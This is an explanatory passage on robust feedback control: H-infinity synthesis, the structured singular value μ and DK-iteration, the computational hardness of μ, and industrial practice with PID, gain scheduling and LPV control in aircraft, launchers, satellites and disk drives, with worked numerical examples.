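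Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, asked when one controller can stabilize a family of plants. For plants with one input and one output, such a controller exists if the plants all have the same number of zeros, the zeros stay within a bounded region of the left half-plane, and the gain at very high frequencies keeps its sign. The poles may move freely, even from stable to unstable. But the proof uses very high gains, and Kwakernaak left open the case of perturbations that change the plant's form at high frequencies. Such perturbations can make a high-gain loop unstable. For example, any positive gain k stabilizes an integrator without delay, but with a delay τ only positive gains below π/(2τ) do.

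### Weights, Riccati equations and the search over γ

In H-infinity synthesis the weights are the specification. Requiring |W₁S| < 1 keeps the sensitivity below 1/|W₁| at every frequency, while |WT| < 1 protects against the uncertainty set. Doyle and colleagues show that the sensitivity bound holds for every plant in the set exactly when

|W₁S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency

Since S + T = 1, no controller can meet this condition if both weights are 1 or more at the same frequency. The designer therefore can't require disturbance reduction at frequencies where the model may be wrong by 100%.

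In the general problem, the vector w contains all outside inputs (disturbances, sensor noise and commands), and the vector z contains everything that should stay small. The weights become part of an enlarged plant. The designer then looks for a controller that makes the loop stable and keeps the norm of the map from w to z below a chosen number γ. By 1984, researchers had a procedure that solved this in principle, but it used several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced controllers with many state variables.

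Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two Riccati equations of the enlarged plant's own size. In their basic case the plant is

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u

where z contains C₁x and u, and the measurement is C₂x plus noise. The unknown matrices X and Y satisfy

AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0

AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0

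A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have stabilizing, positive semidefinite solutions, X and Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². These solutions also determine a controller with as many state variables as the enlarged plant. Without the γ⁻² terms, the equations are those of LQR and the Kalman filter, so the method reduces to LQG as γ goes to infinity.

The formulas test one value of γ at a time. A computer lowers γ if the three conditions hold, raises it if they fail, and repeats until it has closed in on the smallest achievable value. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u + w, with measurement y = x + v and z consisting of x and u, this takes only a few lines. Both Riccati equations become

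(1 − γ⁻²)X² − 2X − 1 = 0

so X = Y, and the last condition is X² < γ². At γ = 3 the solution is X = 2.67, and its square, 7.1, is below 9. At γ = 2.5 the square is 7.9, which exceeds 6.25, so no controller achieves that bound. The search converges on 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

| Bound γ | K(s), where u = −K(s)y | Largest amplification | Average cost with white noise | Phase margin | Extra delay tolerated |
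|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LQG) | 5.83/(s + 3.83) | 5.37 | 16.5 | 31° | 0.51 |
| 4 | 11.0/(s + 5.69) | 3.72 | 20.9 | 42° | 0.47 |
| 3 | 34.4/(s + 14.3) | 2.99 | 51.8 | 57° | 0.46 |

LQG minimizes the average cost, which is the mean of x² + u² when both noises have unit intensity. Requiring γ = 4 lowers the largest amplification by 31% and raises the average cost by 27%. Reducing γ from 4 to 3 more than doubles the average cost, because the faster controller passes much more sensor noise to the motor. Engineers therefore often choose a γ well above the smallest possible value.

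The same figures also measure robustness. By the small-gain theorem, the loop with γ = 3 is guaranteed to tolerate any unknown stable dynamics that feed x and u back into w and v with a gain below 0.33. For LQG, the guarantee holds only below 0.19. However, the loop with γ = 3 tolerates slightly less pure delay than LQG, 0.46 time units instead of 0.51. The specification did not include delay, so a designer who cares about it has to add a weight for it.

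### The disturbance as an opponent

The γ⁻² terms come from the theory of games. One player chooses u to minimize

∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

and the other chooses w to maximize it, paying γ² for each unit of energy spent on the disturbance. If the controller can hold this integral at or below zero from rest, no disturbance produces more than γ² times its own energy in z. When γ is too small, disturbances are so cheap that the second player can win, and the conditions on the Riccati equations fail.

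When the state is known, the worst disturbance is w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx. In the example with γ = 3 this is w = 0.30x, which pushes the state outward in proportion to its deviation. The plant then behaves like dx/dt = 1.30x + u, so the worst disturbance has the same effect as a parameter error. The controller includes this predicted disturbance when it estimates the state. Its filter also depends on C₁, which defines what the designer wants to keep small, whereas a Kalman filter does not depend on the cost function. Doyle, Glover and colleagues still found a form of the separation principle, in which the filter estimates the best control input under the worst disturbance.

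### Limits that no choice of controller removes

When S is below 1 at some frequencies, it generally has to exceed 1 at others. Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, makes this exact. If the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles)

For a stable loop function L the right side is zero, so reducing disturbances in one frequency band requires an equal area of amplification elsewhere. Unstable poles increase the amplification required. With unlimited bandwidth, the designer could spread the amplification thinly enough to be harmless, but unmodelled dynamics limit the usable band.

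Suppose the plant has one unstable pole at 1, and the model is too inaccurate above 5 radians per second to use feedback there, so S is close to 1. The designer wants to reduce disturbances tenfold up to 1 radian per second. The integral of ln|S| between 1 and 5 must then be π + ln 10, or about 5.4. The average of ln|S| over that band is 1.36, so |S| reaches at least 3.9 somewhere in it, and the loop's frequency response comes within 0.26 of −1. The integral applies to any linear controller of this kind, whether its gains come from a Riccati equation or a learning algorithm.

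The choice of sensor can greatly reduce robustness. Doyle and colleagues consider an inverted pendulum on a cart when the controller measures only the cart's position. If the pendulum has a tenth of the cart's mass, their bound shows that the peak of |T| is at least 42, so no linear controller is robust to an unknown relative error of 2.4% at all frequencies. They suggest balancing a stick on the palm of the hand, which is manageable while looking at the top but impossible while looking only at the bottom.

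Saturation, the limit on what a motor can deliver, fits poorly into this theory. A weight on u discourages large commands but doesn't enforce a limit. A saturated motor acts like one with a lower gain. Under a very large command its effective gain approaches zero, and no controller can stabilize an unstable plant under that condition. For example, if the plant dx/dt = x + u accepts only inputs between −1 and 1, no input can return x to zero once it exceeds 1. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II*, gave stability conditions for loops with nonlinear elements of bounded gain, but the Riccati equations assume a linear plant. Doyle and colleagues answer that engineers build most systems to be nearly linear and that a good controller keeps them in their nearly linear range. This defence is fair in normal operation but weaker after a large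 disturbance, such as a robot being knocked sideways.

Doyle and colleagues write that assuming the set contains the real plant always requires some "leap of faith", since a finite number of experiments can't cover everything a plant might do. A weight that is too small leaves the real plant out of the set, while one that is too large reduces performance or makes the problem unsolvable. A single disk can be a crude description when several parts of a plant are uncertain at once, and from 1982 control engineers developed the structured singular value for that case.

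## Structured uncertainty and mu-synthesis, 1982 to 1994

In 1978 Doyle published an example that robust control textbooks still use. A cylindrical satellite spins about its axis of symmetry, and a controller regulates its rates of turn ω₁ and ω₂ about the other two axes with the torques u₁ and u₂. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* uses these equations, in which 10 is the spin rate:

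dω₁/dt = 10ω₂ + u₁

dω₂/dt = −10ω₁ + u₂

The sensors measure two combinations of the satellite's rotation rates, y₁ = ω₁ + 10ω₂ and y₂ = ω₂ − 10ω₁. When there are no commands, the controller applies u = −y. The terms with the factor 10 then cancel, which leaves dω₁/dt = −ω₁ and dω₂/dt = −ω₂. Each rate decays independently of the other, as if the satellite had two separate, simple loops.

Now let the actuators deliver (1 + δ₁)u₁ and (1 + δ₂)u₂ instead of u₁ and u₂. The closed loop becomes

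dω₁/dt = −(1 + δ₁)ω₁ − 10δ₁ω₂

dω₂/dt = 10δ₂ω₁ − (1 + δ₂)ω₂

and its characteristic polynomial is

s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + (1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂)

A polynomial of this form is stable exactly when both coefficients are positive. If only the first gain is wrong, the constant term is 1 + δ₁, so the loop stays stable for any positive gain. MathWorks also computes a phase margin of 90 degrees for each loop. But if δ₁ = −δ and δ₂ = δ, the constant term is 1 − 101δ², which turns negative once δ exceeds 1/√101, or about 0.0995. With errors of 10%, the loop has a pole at +0.005 and the satellite slowly starts to tumble.

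The gain errors prevent the controller from fully cancelling the coupling. When the errors have opposite signs, the remaining coupling makes each rate drive the other upward with strength 10δ, which outweighs the damping above δ = 0.0995. Equal errors are harmless because the constant term is then 1 + 2δ + 101δ², which is always positive. An engineer who varied one gain at a time, or both by the same factor, would miss the instability.

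Military specifications for flight control required engineers to test one feedback loop at a time, with every other loop at its nominal gain and phase. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) quote these specifications in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* and object that an aircraft's altitude and speed change the effectiveness of all its control surfaces at once. They also give an example of a multi-input LQR whose gain margins are vanishingly small because of the form of the effort weight R.

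### The structured singular value

The single-block H-infinity tests put everything unknown into one block Δ and limit only its size. For the satellite, that block would be a full 2 × 2 matrix. Such a matrix allows crossfeeds, where the command to one actuator leaks into the other. If the hardware rules out crossfeeds, the test covers errors that cannot happen. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, μ ("mu"), which accounts for where the errors can occur.

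To use it, the engineer first redraws the loop with all the unknown pieces in Δ and everything known in a second system, M. Packard and Doyle demonstrate this in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (1993) on a mass with a spring and a damper. The mass, stiffness and damping constants each have a nominal value and a relative error, and Δ is a diagonal matrix of the three errors. A constant that enters the equations in several places may take up several diagonal entries, all with the same value. Unmodelled dynamics take up a full block, whose entries can all differ.

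At each frequency M is a matrix of complex numbers. A wave can sustain itself in the loop when the determinant det(I − MΔ) is zero, where I is the identity matrix. The definition is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

and μ is 0 if no such Δ exists. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, the most by which it can lengthen any vector. For a diagonal Δ, this is simply the largest of the individual errors. If the nominal loop is stable, it remains stable for every Δ of size up to β exactly when μ is below 1/β at all frequencies. A peak μ of 2 therefore means that the loop tolerates half of the uncertainty in the model.

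The following matrix shows how much the structure can matter:

M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]]

The matrix M = [0 10; 0.1 0] has a largest singular value of 10, so a test that ignores structure guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. That limit is correct if Δ may be any matrix, because det(I − MΔ) is zero when the only nonzero entry of Δ is a 0.1 in the lower left corner. If Δ is diagonal, with independent errors δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − δ₁δ₂, which is zero only if at least one error has size 1 or more. So μ is 1, and the system tolerates errors ten times as large as the unstructured test allows.

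A plant in a NASA lecture behaves in much the same way. It has two integrators, and the second input also feeds into the first output, ten times as strongly. With unit feedback in both channels, independent gain errors never destabilize the loop as long as both gains stay positive. But if a fifth of the first actuator's command leaks into the second with its sign reversed, the loop reaches the edge of instability. The H-infinity norm for this loop is about 5.1, and the peak of μ for independent errors is 1. The engineer should use the H-infinity norm if the wiring allows commands to leak between actuators, and μ if it does not.

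For the satellite, by contrast, the matrix in feedback with the gain errors at frequency zero is, up to sign, [[1, 10], [−10, 1]]. Its largest singular value is √101, and μ for independent errors is the same, because two opposite gain errors are as dangerous as any error matrix of that size. An ordinary H-infinity test would therefore have detected this problem.

### Scaling matrices

The definition doesn't provide a way to compute μ, because it asks for a search through every Δ. Packard and Doyle start from two quantities that are easy to compute:

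ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M)

Here ρ is again the largest absolute eigenvalue, and σ̄ is the largest singular value. The left side is exact if Δ is one unknown number times the identity matrix, and the right side is exact if Δ is a single full block. For block structures in between, the gap can be arbitrarily large.

A change of units narrows it. Take a positive diagonal matrix D and replace M by DMD⁻¹. With independent errors on the diagonal, DΔD⁻¹ = Δ, so this rescales the signals between M and Δ and leaves the errors as they were. μ doesn't change, but σ̄ does. For the matrix above and D with diagonal entries d and 1,

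DMD⁻¹ = [[0, 10d], [0.1/d, 0]]

The largest singular value is the larger of 10d and 0.1/d. At d = 0.1 both are 1, so the upper bound drops from 10 to 1, the true value. In general, the upper bound is the smallest σ̄(DMD⁻¹) over all D that preserve the structure of Δ in this way.

Finding the best D is a convex problem, so a computer can't get stuck at a poor solution. The condition σ̄(DMD⁻¹) < β is equivalent to

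M*XM − β²X < 0, with X = D²

where M* is the conjugate transpose and "< 0" means that all eigenvalues are negative. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on an unknown matrix that standard software can solve.

Searching directly for a dangerous Δ gives a lower bound on μ. Packard and Doyle show that the best possible lower bound equals μ, but the search has many local maxima and may miss the right one. A computer can reliably find the upper bound, but this bound may be greater than μ. Raymond Redheffer proved around 1960, long before control engineers took notice, that the upper bound is exact for two full blocks. Engineers at Honeywell found by experiment that the two bounds usually agreed to within a few percent, before anyone had a proof that explained why.

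The choice of D also determines which errors the guarantee covers. A different D at each frequency is enough if Δ is linear and doesn't change with time. If a gain drifts during flight, as when an aircraft descends, the engineer needs the stricter test with one D for all frequencies, which also covers nonlinear and time-varying errors. Packard and Doyle note that the gap between the two tests can be arbitrarily large.

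### Robust performance as one more block

A loop can be stable for every plant in the set and still perform badly on some of them. Suppose the performance requirement is that the gain from the disturbances w to the errors z stays below 1 at all frequencies. By the small-gain theorem and its converse for linear systems, this holds exactly when the loop would remain stable with any stable system of norm at most 1 feeding z back into w. This fictitious perturbation turns the performance requirement into a stability requirement.

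The engineer can therefore put this fictitious block on the diagonal next to the actual uncertainty and compute μ for both together. If μ is below 1 at all frequencies, every plant in the set is stable and meets the performance requirement. Otherwise, at least one plant is unstable or misses the requirement. *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) introduced this use of μ as a measure of performance.

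For a plant with one input and one output, the test can be worked out by hand. Take the weights W and W₁ from H-infinity design, and let δ₁ be the model error and δ₂ the fictitious perturbation. The product term in the determinant cancels, leaving

det(I − MΔ) = 1 + WTδ₁ − W₁Sδ₂

The smallest errors that bring this to zero have size 1/(|W₁S| + |WT|), so μ = |W₁S| + |WT|. Requiring μ < 1 is therefore the same as the robust performance condition of H-infinity design. If both terms are 0.6 at some frequency, the nominal plant meets the performance requirement and the whole set is stable, but μ is 1.2, so some plant in the set misses the requirement.

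This construction needs the same norm for disturbances and for model errors. Doyle later admitted that the field had "compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything". White noise describes many real disturbances better than a worst-case signal does, but LQG's average cost doesn't combine with uncertainty blocks in this way.

### DK-iteration

Computing μ tests a finished controller. Designing a controller to make μ small is called μ-synthesis, and Bevrani (2023), in *Structured Singular Value*, notes that no direct method exists for it. Designers minimize the upper bound instead:

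minimize over K and D: the peak over frequency of σ̄(D M(K) D⁻¹)

M(K) is the loop with controller K in place. If D is fixed, this is an ordinary H-infinity problem, and the two Riccati equations solve it. If K is fixed, finding D is the convex problem from above, once per frequency. DK-iteration alternates between the two:

1. Set D to the identity matrix and compute an H-infinity controller K.
2. Keep K and find the best D at each frequency on a grid.
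3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to each entry of D, because the Riccati equations need D as a dynamic system and not as a list of numbers.
4. Build the fitted D into the enlarged plant, compute a new K, and return to step 2 until μ stops falling.

MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* applies this to the same satellite. It starts with a conventional H-infinity design, which has good margins (a gain margin of about 3 and a phase margin of 50 degrees) if the errors are all at the plant's inputs or all at its outputs. With errors at both ends at once, gain changes of less than 1% can destabilize the system. The μ controller is designed for any spin rate from 7 to 13 and for a gain error of up to about 10%, with a corresponding phase error, in each of the two inputs and two outputs.

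| Quantity | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of fitted D | 24 | 56 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| Norm after computing K | 175.9 | 1.210 | 1.167 | 1.168 | 1.172 |
| Peak μ (upper bound) after computing D | 2.593 | 1.210 | 1.167 | 1.168 | 1.172 |
| Upper bound after fitting D | 2.606 | 1.223 | 1.183 | 1.175 | 1.177 |

In the first round, the plain H-infinity norm is 68 times the scaled bound for the same controller, so almost all of the norm comes from ignoring the structure of the uncertainty. The second round brings most of the improvement. In later rounds, the fitting step raises the bound about as much as the new controller lowers it.

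The final value of 1.17 misses the target of 1. It means that for uncertainty up to 85% of its modelled size, the weighted errors stay within 1.17 times their limit. Still, the loop now tolerates gain factors between 0.64 and 1.56 at all four points at once, whereas the first design tolerated gain changes of less than 1%. The plant has two state variables, but the controller has dozens, because every fitted D adds states to the enlarged plant and so to the controller. Engineers usually simplify such a controller and then check μ again.

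DK-iteration may stop at a controller that is far from the best, because each step is convex but the joint problem in K and D is not. Alternating between two variables can also stall at a sharp crease in the function, where lowering it requires changing both variables together. For example, 2|x − y| + |x + y| equals 2 at x = y = 1, and changing either variable alone increases it, but moving both to 0 reduces it to 0. The largest singular value also has creases of this kind.

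Packard and Doyle give an example with three signals in which the good scalings don't even form one connected region. Two positive numbers z₁ and z₂ describe the scaling, and a controller that meets the target exists exactly when

z₁ + z₂ > 2 and 1/z₁ + 1/z₂ > 200

The points (0.004, 3) and (3, 0.004) both qualify, but the point halfway between them does not. The good scalings lie in two thin regions along the axes. In a larger problem, one region may contain a much better design than another, and an iteration that only makes small improvements won't move between them. Restarting from a different D sometimes helps, but doesn't prove that the result is the best.

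### The cost of computing μ

In 1994 Richard Braatz, Peter Young, Doyle and Manfred Morari proved that computing μ exactly is NP-hard when Δ contains real parameters. If an NP-hard problem had an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the problem, so would many difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. No such algorithm is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, showed that approximating μ with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

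Checking stability becomes difficult because the number of combinations of extreme values doubles with each uncertain parameter. The satellite has two uncertain gains, so errors of ±10% give four combinations, two of which are unstable. Ten parameters give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Even checking all of them isn't enough in general, because a loop halfway between two stable ones can be unstable, as in the earlier example.

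The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many practical problems are easier. But an engineer with dozens of uncertain parameters can't count on an exact answer, so software computes the two bounds. If the upper bound is below 1, the guarantee holds for the whole set. If the lower bound is above 1, the program has found a specific plant that fails, which the engineer can run in a detailed simulation. If 1 lies between the bounds, they don't establish whether the guarantee holds. For the original satellite loop, MathWorks' program puts the disk margin for both channels together between 0.0997 and 0.0999, so the margin is known to within 0.0002.

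The bounds are worse when parameters are real. A spring's stiffness is a real number, but the basic theory allows every δ to be complex, which amounts to a stiffness with a phase lag. For example, a lightly damped mass on a spring with the polynomial s² + 0.1s + 1 + δ stays stable for any real stiffness error above −100%, but a complex δ of size 0.1 can cancel the damping, so the complex test is conservative by a factor of ten. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, already considered parameters known to be real. The usual upper bound for them adds a second scaling matrix, G, to account for the fact that a real δ can't shift phase. Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997), in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D, G)-Scaling*, study when this bound is exact. For the lower bound, *Computation of µ with real and complex uncertainties* (1990) gives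 an algorithm that handles real and complex blocks together and needs only matrix-vector products at each step, which take little computation.

With real parameters, μ can also change discontinuously with frequency. The satellite can have a pole on the imaginary axis at a nonzero frequency only if 2 + δ₁ + δ₂ = 0, which requires an error of at least 100% in one channel. So for real gain errors, μ is 10.05 at frequency zero and no more than 1 everywhere else. A program that checks a grid of frequencies starting at 0.01 would miss the peak at zero. If the errors may be complex, μ falls off smoothly as 10.05/√(1 + ω²), and the same grid gives nearly the correct peak.

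Some current programs search directly for the peak value of μ. JuliaHub's *Robustness analysis of a MIMO system* compares such a search, which works on the state equations, with a frequency grid. The peak μ in its example is 7.33, so the loop tolerates only 13.6% of the modelled uncertainty. If a gap between the bounds on μ persists, a program can repeatedly halve a parameter's range and compute bounds for each piece, although the number of pieces may grow exponentially. An engineer can also combine several small errors into one full block, which makes the computation easier but the result more conservative, or test randomly drawn plants and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

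## H-infinity, PID and gain scheduling in industry since 1990

By 1990 engineers could compute H-infinity and μ controllers, but few machines used them. *H∞ Aerospace Control Design* (Hyde, 1995) describes a large gap between theory and practice, with very few designs for real industrial problems. Hyde's project was an early attempt to close this gap, on an aircraft whose behavior changes drastically in flight.

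### The Harrier flights

*Taking H control into flight* (Hyde and Glover, 1993) describes a controller for the longitudinal motion of the Harrier jump jet, which swivels its engine nozzles to hover, land vertically or fly like an ordinary aircraft. In the hover, hardly any air moves over the tail, so the pilot steers with small jets of air at the aircraft's extremities. The control surfaces gradually take over as the aircraft accelerates. Hyde and Glover used loop shaping, in which the designer first adds simple filters to the plant so that the loop gain is high at low frequencies and low at high ones, as in classical design. An H-infinity calculation then finds the controller that makes this shaped loop as robust as possible.

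The calculation uses its own kind of uncertainty set. Write the shaped plant as N/M, where N and M are stable transfer functions scaled so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency. The set contains all plants

(N + Δ₁)/(M + Δ₂)

for which the two perturbations together have a norm below ε. An error in the denominator can move a pole from the stable side to the unstable side, which multiplicative uncertainty does not allow. The largest ε that one controller can handle follows directly from two Riccati equations, without a search over γ. For the integrator 1/s it is 0.71, and the best controller is a gain of 1. If ε is 0.3, the gain can rise by a factor of 1.86, or the phase can lag by 35 degrees, before the loop can become unstable. A much lower ε tells the designer that the plant can't support the chosen loop shape robustly, and that the filters need to change.

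These controllers were not yet ready to load into a flight computer. According to *Flight Control Systems*, a book on practical design, they had many state variables and it was unclear how to adjust them as the flight condition changed. After a first phase on a computer model of the aircraft, British research agencies paid for two more years of work at Cambridge University to prepare a version for flight. Hyde and Glover worked on actuator limits and changing flight conditions, and pilots flew the controller in a simulator. Hyde recalls in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier* that the design at first switched between separate controllers for different conditions. In *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) report successful flights on a research Harrier at Bedford. They see potential for shorter design times and better robustness,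 though tests on one research aircraft could hardly establish either in general.

### Spacecraft, rockets and disk drives

Engineers have good reasons to try robust control on spacecraft, because the long solar panels bend slowly with very little damping and nobody can test the whole vehicle in weightlessness before launch. European space companies began to study H-infinity control in the early 1990s and compared it with the PID and LQG controllers of the previous decade, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *H-infinity Control for European Telecommunication Satellites* (2019). Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites*, list Airbus's early uses, starting with SILEX, a laser link between satellites, in 1998 and including the orbit controllers of Mars Express in 2003 and of the comet probe Rosetta in 2004.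 Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry engagement with control research*, call Rosetta the first use of H-infinity control in space. The Airbus list contradicts this and is probably right, since Airbus engineers helped to write it.

Samad and colleagues say that traditional designs could not achieve the pointing performance that Rosetta needed with its large flexible panels. Their other space example is the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo ship that flew to the International Space Station five times between 2008 and 2015. It used a robust controller for all six directions of motion and docked to within about 2 cm, compared with 8 to 9 cm for the Russian Progress and Soyuz. The controller may not explain the whole difference, because the European ship also had optical sensors that measure distance by timing light.

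Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier report in *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* (2017) that Ariane 5 has used H-infinity control since a test flight in 2001. A rocket in the atmosphere is aerodynamically unstable, its body bends, and propellant sloshes in its tanks. H-infinity control let designers choose the compromise between these problems at each frequency, and Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues credit it with better performance and lower development cost. But the Ariane team had to limit the model's detail and the number of objectives, because increasing either adds state variables to the controller.

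Hard disk drives with robust control far outnumber any aerospace application. Samad and colleagues write that Seagate has shipped billions of suspensions, the arms that carry the read heads, with μ-synthesis as the main feedback method since 2007. One coauthor works at Seagate, so this is partly the company's own account, but the choice makes sense because the dynamics vary from drive to drive and engineers can't tune each one by hand.

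### The IFAC surveys

These cases are exceptions. In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) surveyed its 77 members. The 66 who answered rated the impact of each technology as high across several sectors, high in one sector, medium, low or none, and predicted what its impact would be in five years (IFAC, 2019).

| Technology | High impact in 2018 | Low or no impact in 2018 | High impact expected |
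|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

These are committee members' opinions, not counts of controllers in service. Samad and colleagues suspect that many members did not know about successful applications, which companies often keep confidential. Among the 14 respondents with an aerospace background, 36% rated the impact of robust control as high, compared with 9% of the 34 from process industries such as refining and chemicals. PID also ranked first in an earlier IFAC survey, but that survey had only 23 respondents, according to a blog post by Thapliyal. The most recent of these figures are from 2018, eight years ago.

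The process industries still use PID alongside model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly predicts the plant's behavior a short time ahead and chooses the inputs with the best predicted outcome. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes MPC as the most successful method for choosing the target values that PID loops then follow.

The way companies use their controllers plausibly explains the gap between sectors. Samad and colleagues point out that a single chemical reactor may produce tens of millions of dollars' worth of goods a year, so an engineer can tune its controller on site and change it later. A carmaker puts the same controller into a huge number of cars, and correcting it means a recall. Designing for a whole set of plants is worth more when nobody can adjust the individual machine.

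### PID control

Let e(t) be the difference between the desired and the measured value. A PID controller computes

u(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D de/dt

The proportional term reacts to the present error. The derivative term reacts to the error's rate of change, so it acts before the error becomes large. The integral term keeps changing as long as there is an error, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. This holds even if the plant's gain differs from its assumed value or an unknown constant load acts on the plant. The integral term therefore gives precise control at rest without an accurate model, provided the engineer makes sure the loop is stable.

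In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a way to choose the three PID gains by testing the machine itself. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises K_P until the loop oscillates steadily. If it oscillates at gain K with period T, the rule sets K_P = 0.6K, K_I = 1.2K/T and K_D = 0.075KT. The plant 1/(s+1)³ oscillates at K = 8 with a period of 3.63, so the gains become 4.8, 2.65 and 2.18. The resulting phase margin is 31 degrees, at the low end of what engineers consider reasonable, and they usually adjust the gains further.

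This experiment measures how much gain the loop tolerates on the real plant, so the result includes the effects of every delay and stray lag. Robust control has to allow for those effects with an uncertainty set. The experiment works on a heating system, where a few minutes of oscillation do no harm, but not on a rocket.

Engineers also know how PID loops go wrong. If a valve is fully open, for example, the integral can keep growing even though the valve can't open any further, and the controller then holds the valve open long after the error has changed sign. This is called windup, and the standard remedy is to stop integrating while the actuator is at its limit.

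Most plant operators prefer PID because it is simple, has few parameters and gives acceptable results when tuned by hand, according to a talk abstract in CERN's *Report of Contributions*. PID also runs on very cheap hardware, and Samad and colleagues mention that some manufacturers of digital thermostats still used 8-bit processors in 2012. They found in a pilot survey that both university teachers and engineers in industry want PID in a first control course, so a company can find people who know how to maintain it. An alternative also has to compete with a controller that engineers may have refined for years. In a separate survey on what drives improvements in products, respondents from aerospace, energy and the process industries ranked lower cost first.

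### Gain scheduling across a flight envelope

The force from an aircraft's control surface is proportional to dynamic pressure, ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is airspeed. If the aircraft accelerates from 100 to 250 metres per second at constant altitude, the same movement of the surface produces 6.25 times the force. This exceeds the gain margins of 2 to 5 that engineers normally design for, so a fixed gain is unlikely to work at both speeds.

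A gain schedule is a table of controller gains for different operating conditions. For an aircraft, engineers choose a grid of speeds and altitudes across the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. At each grid point they derive a linear model for small deviations from steady flight, tune a controller such as a PID, and store its gains. In flight, the computer measures the conditions and interpolates between the nearest entries. Samad and colleagues write that commercial aircraft still fly with gain-scheduled PID loops, partly because certifying anything new takes a long time.

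Stability at every grid point doesn't guarantee stability between the points. Suppose the table has only two entries, a gain of 1 at the lower speed and 0.16 at the higher one, which give the same loop gain at both speeds. Halfway between the two dynamic pressures, interpolation gives a gain of 0.58, but the surface is 3.6 times as effective as at the lower speed. The loop gain is then 2.1 times its intended value, and a loop with a gain margin of 2 is unstable. Engineers can avoid this by using a finer grid and checking between its points.

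However, even checking every point leaves out motion from one to another. Suppose the closed loop behaves like a mass on a spring:

d²x/dt² + 0.2 dx/dt + p(t)x = 0

Here the stiffness p depends on the flight condition and lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For any fixed p in this range, the oscillation loses between 23% and 36% of its size every half-cycle. But if p jumps to 1.5 whenever the mass moves toward the center and to 0.5 whenever it moves away, each swing is 23% larger than the last. The stiff spring accelerates the mass strongly, and the soft spring does little to stop it.

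An aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, can change faster than its altitude because it oscillates with the motion that the controller is supposed to damp. Engineers therefore prefer to schedule gains on slowly changing quantities, such as altitude, and they test rapid maneuvers in simulation.

### Linear parameter-varying control

Linear parameter-varying (LPV) control includes the changing conditions in the stability proof. The model is

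dx/dt = A(p)x + B(p)u

where the controller can measure p during operation, and the designer knows its range and sometimes its maximum rate of change. The controller's own gains depend on p as well. To prove stability, a computer looks for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, a measure of the state's size that is positive away from rest and always decreasing. Let F(p) be the matrix of the closed loop. With one fixed positive definite matrix P, the condition is

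F(p)ᵀP + PF(p) < 0 for every p in the range

Since P doesn't depend on p, V keeps falling no matter how fast p changes. If F is linear in a single parameter p, the computer only has to check this linear matrix inequality at the two ends of p's range.

Protecting against arbitrarily fast changes in p limits the range of p that the guarantee can cover. For the mass on a spring, a suitable P exists exactly when the difference between the square roots of the largest and smallest p is less than the damping coefficient. With a damping coefficient of 0.2, the guarantee can cover p from 0.81 to just under 1.21. Covering the range from 0.5 to 1.5 would require a damping coefficient above 0.52.

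A limit on the rate of change recovers most of what this loses. Let v be the velocity, and allow the Lyapunov function to depend on p:

V = v² + 0.2xv + (p + 0.02)x²

Its rate of change is −0.2v² − (0.2p − dp/dt)x², so the loop is stable over the whole range if p always rises by less than 20% of its current value per time unit. At that limit, p would take 5.5 time units to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, slightly less than the period of an oscillation at p = 1.

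Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues (2017) knew of no LPV method mature enough for launcher controllers with a fixed structure. They kept ordinary gain scheduling and restricted how the controller's poles and zeros could vary, so that it could be interpolated smoothly between design points. Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues did apply LPV design to Vega, Europe's small launcher, in *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle* (2017), and argued that it can reduce the tuning work before each mission.

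### Structured H-infinity tuning

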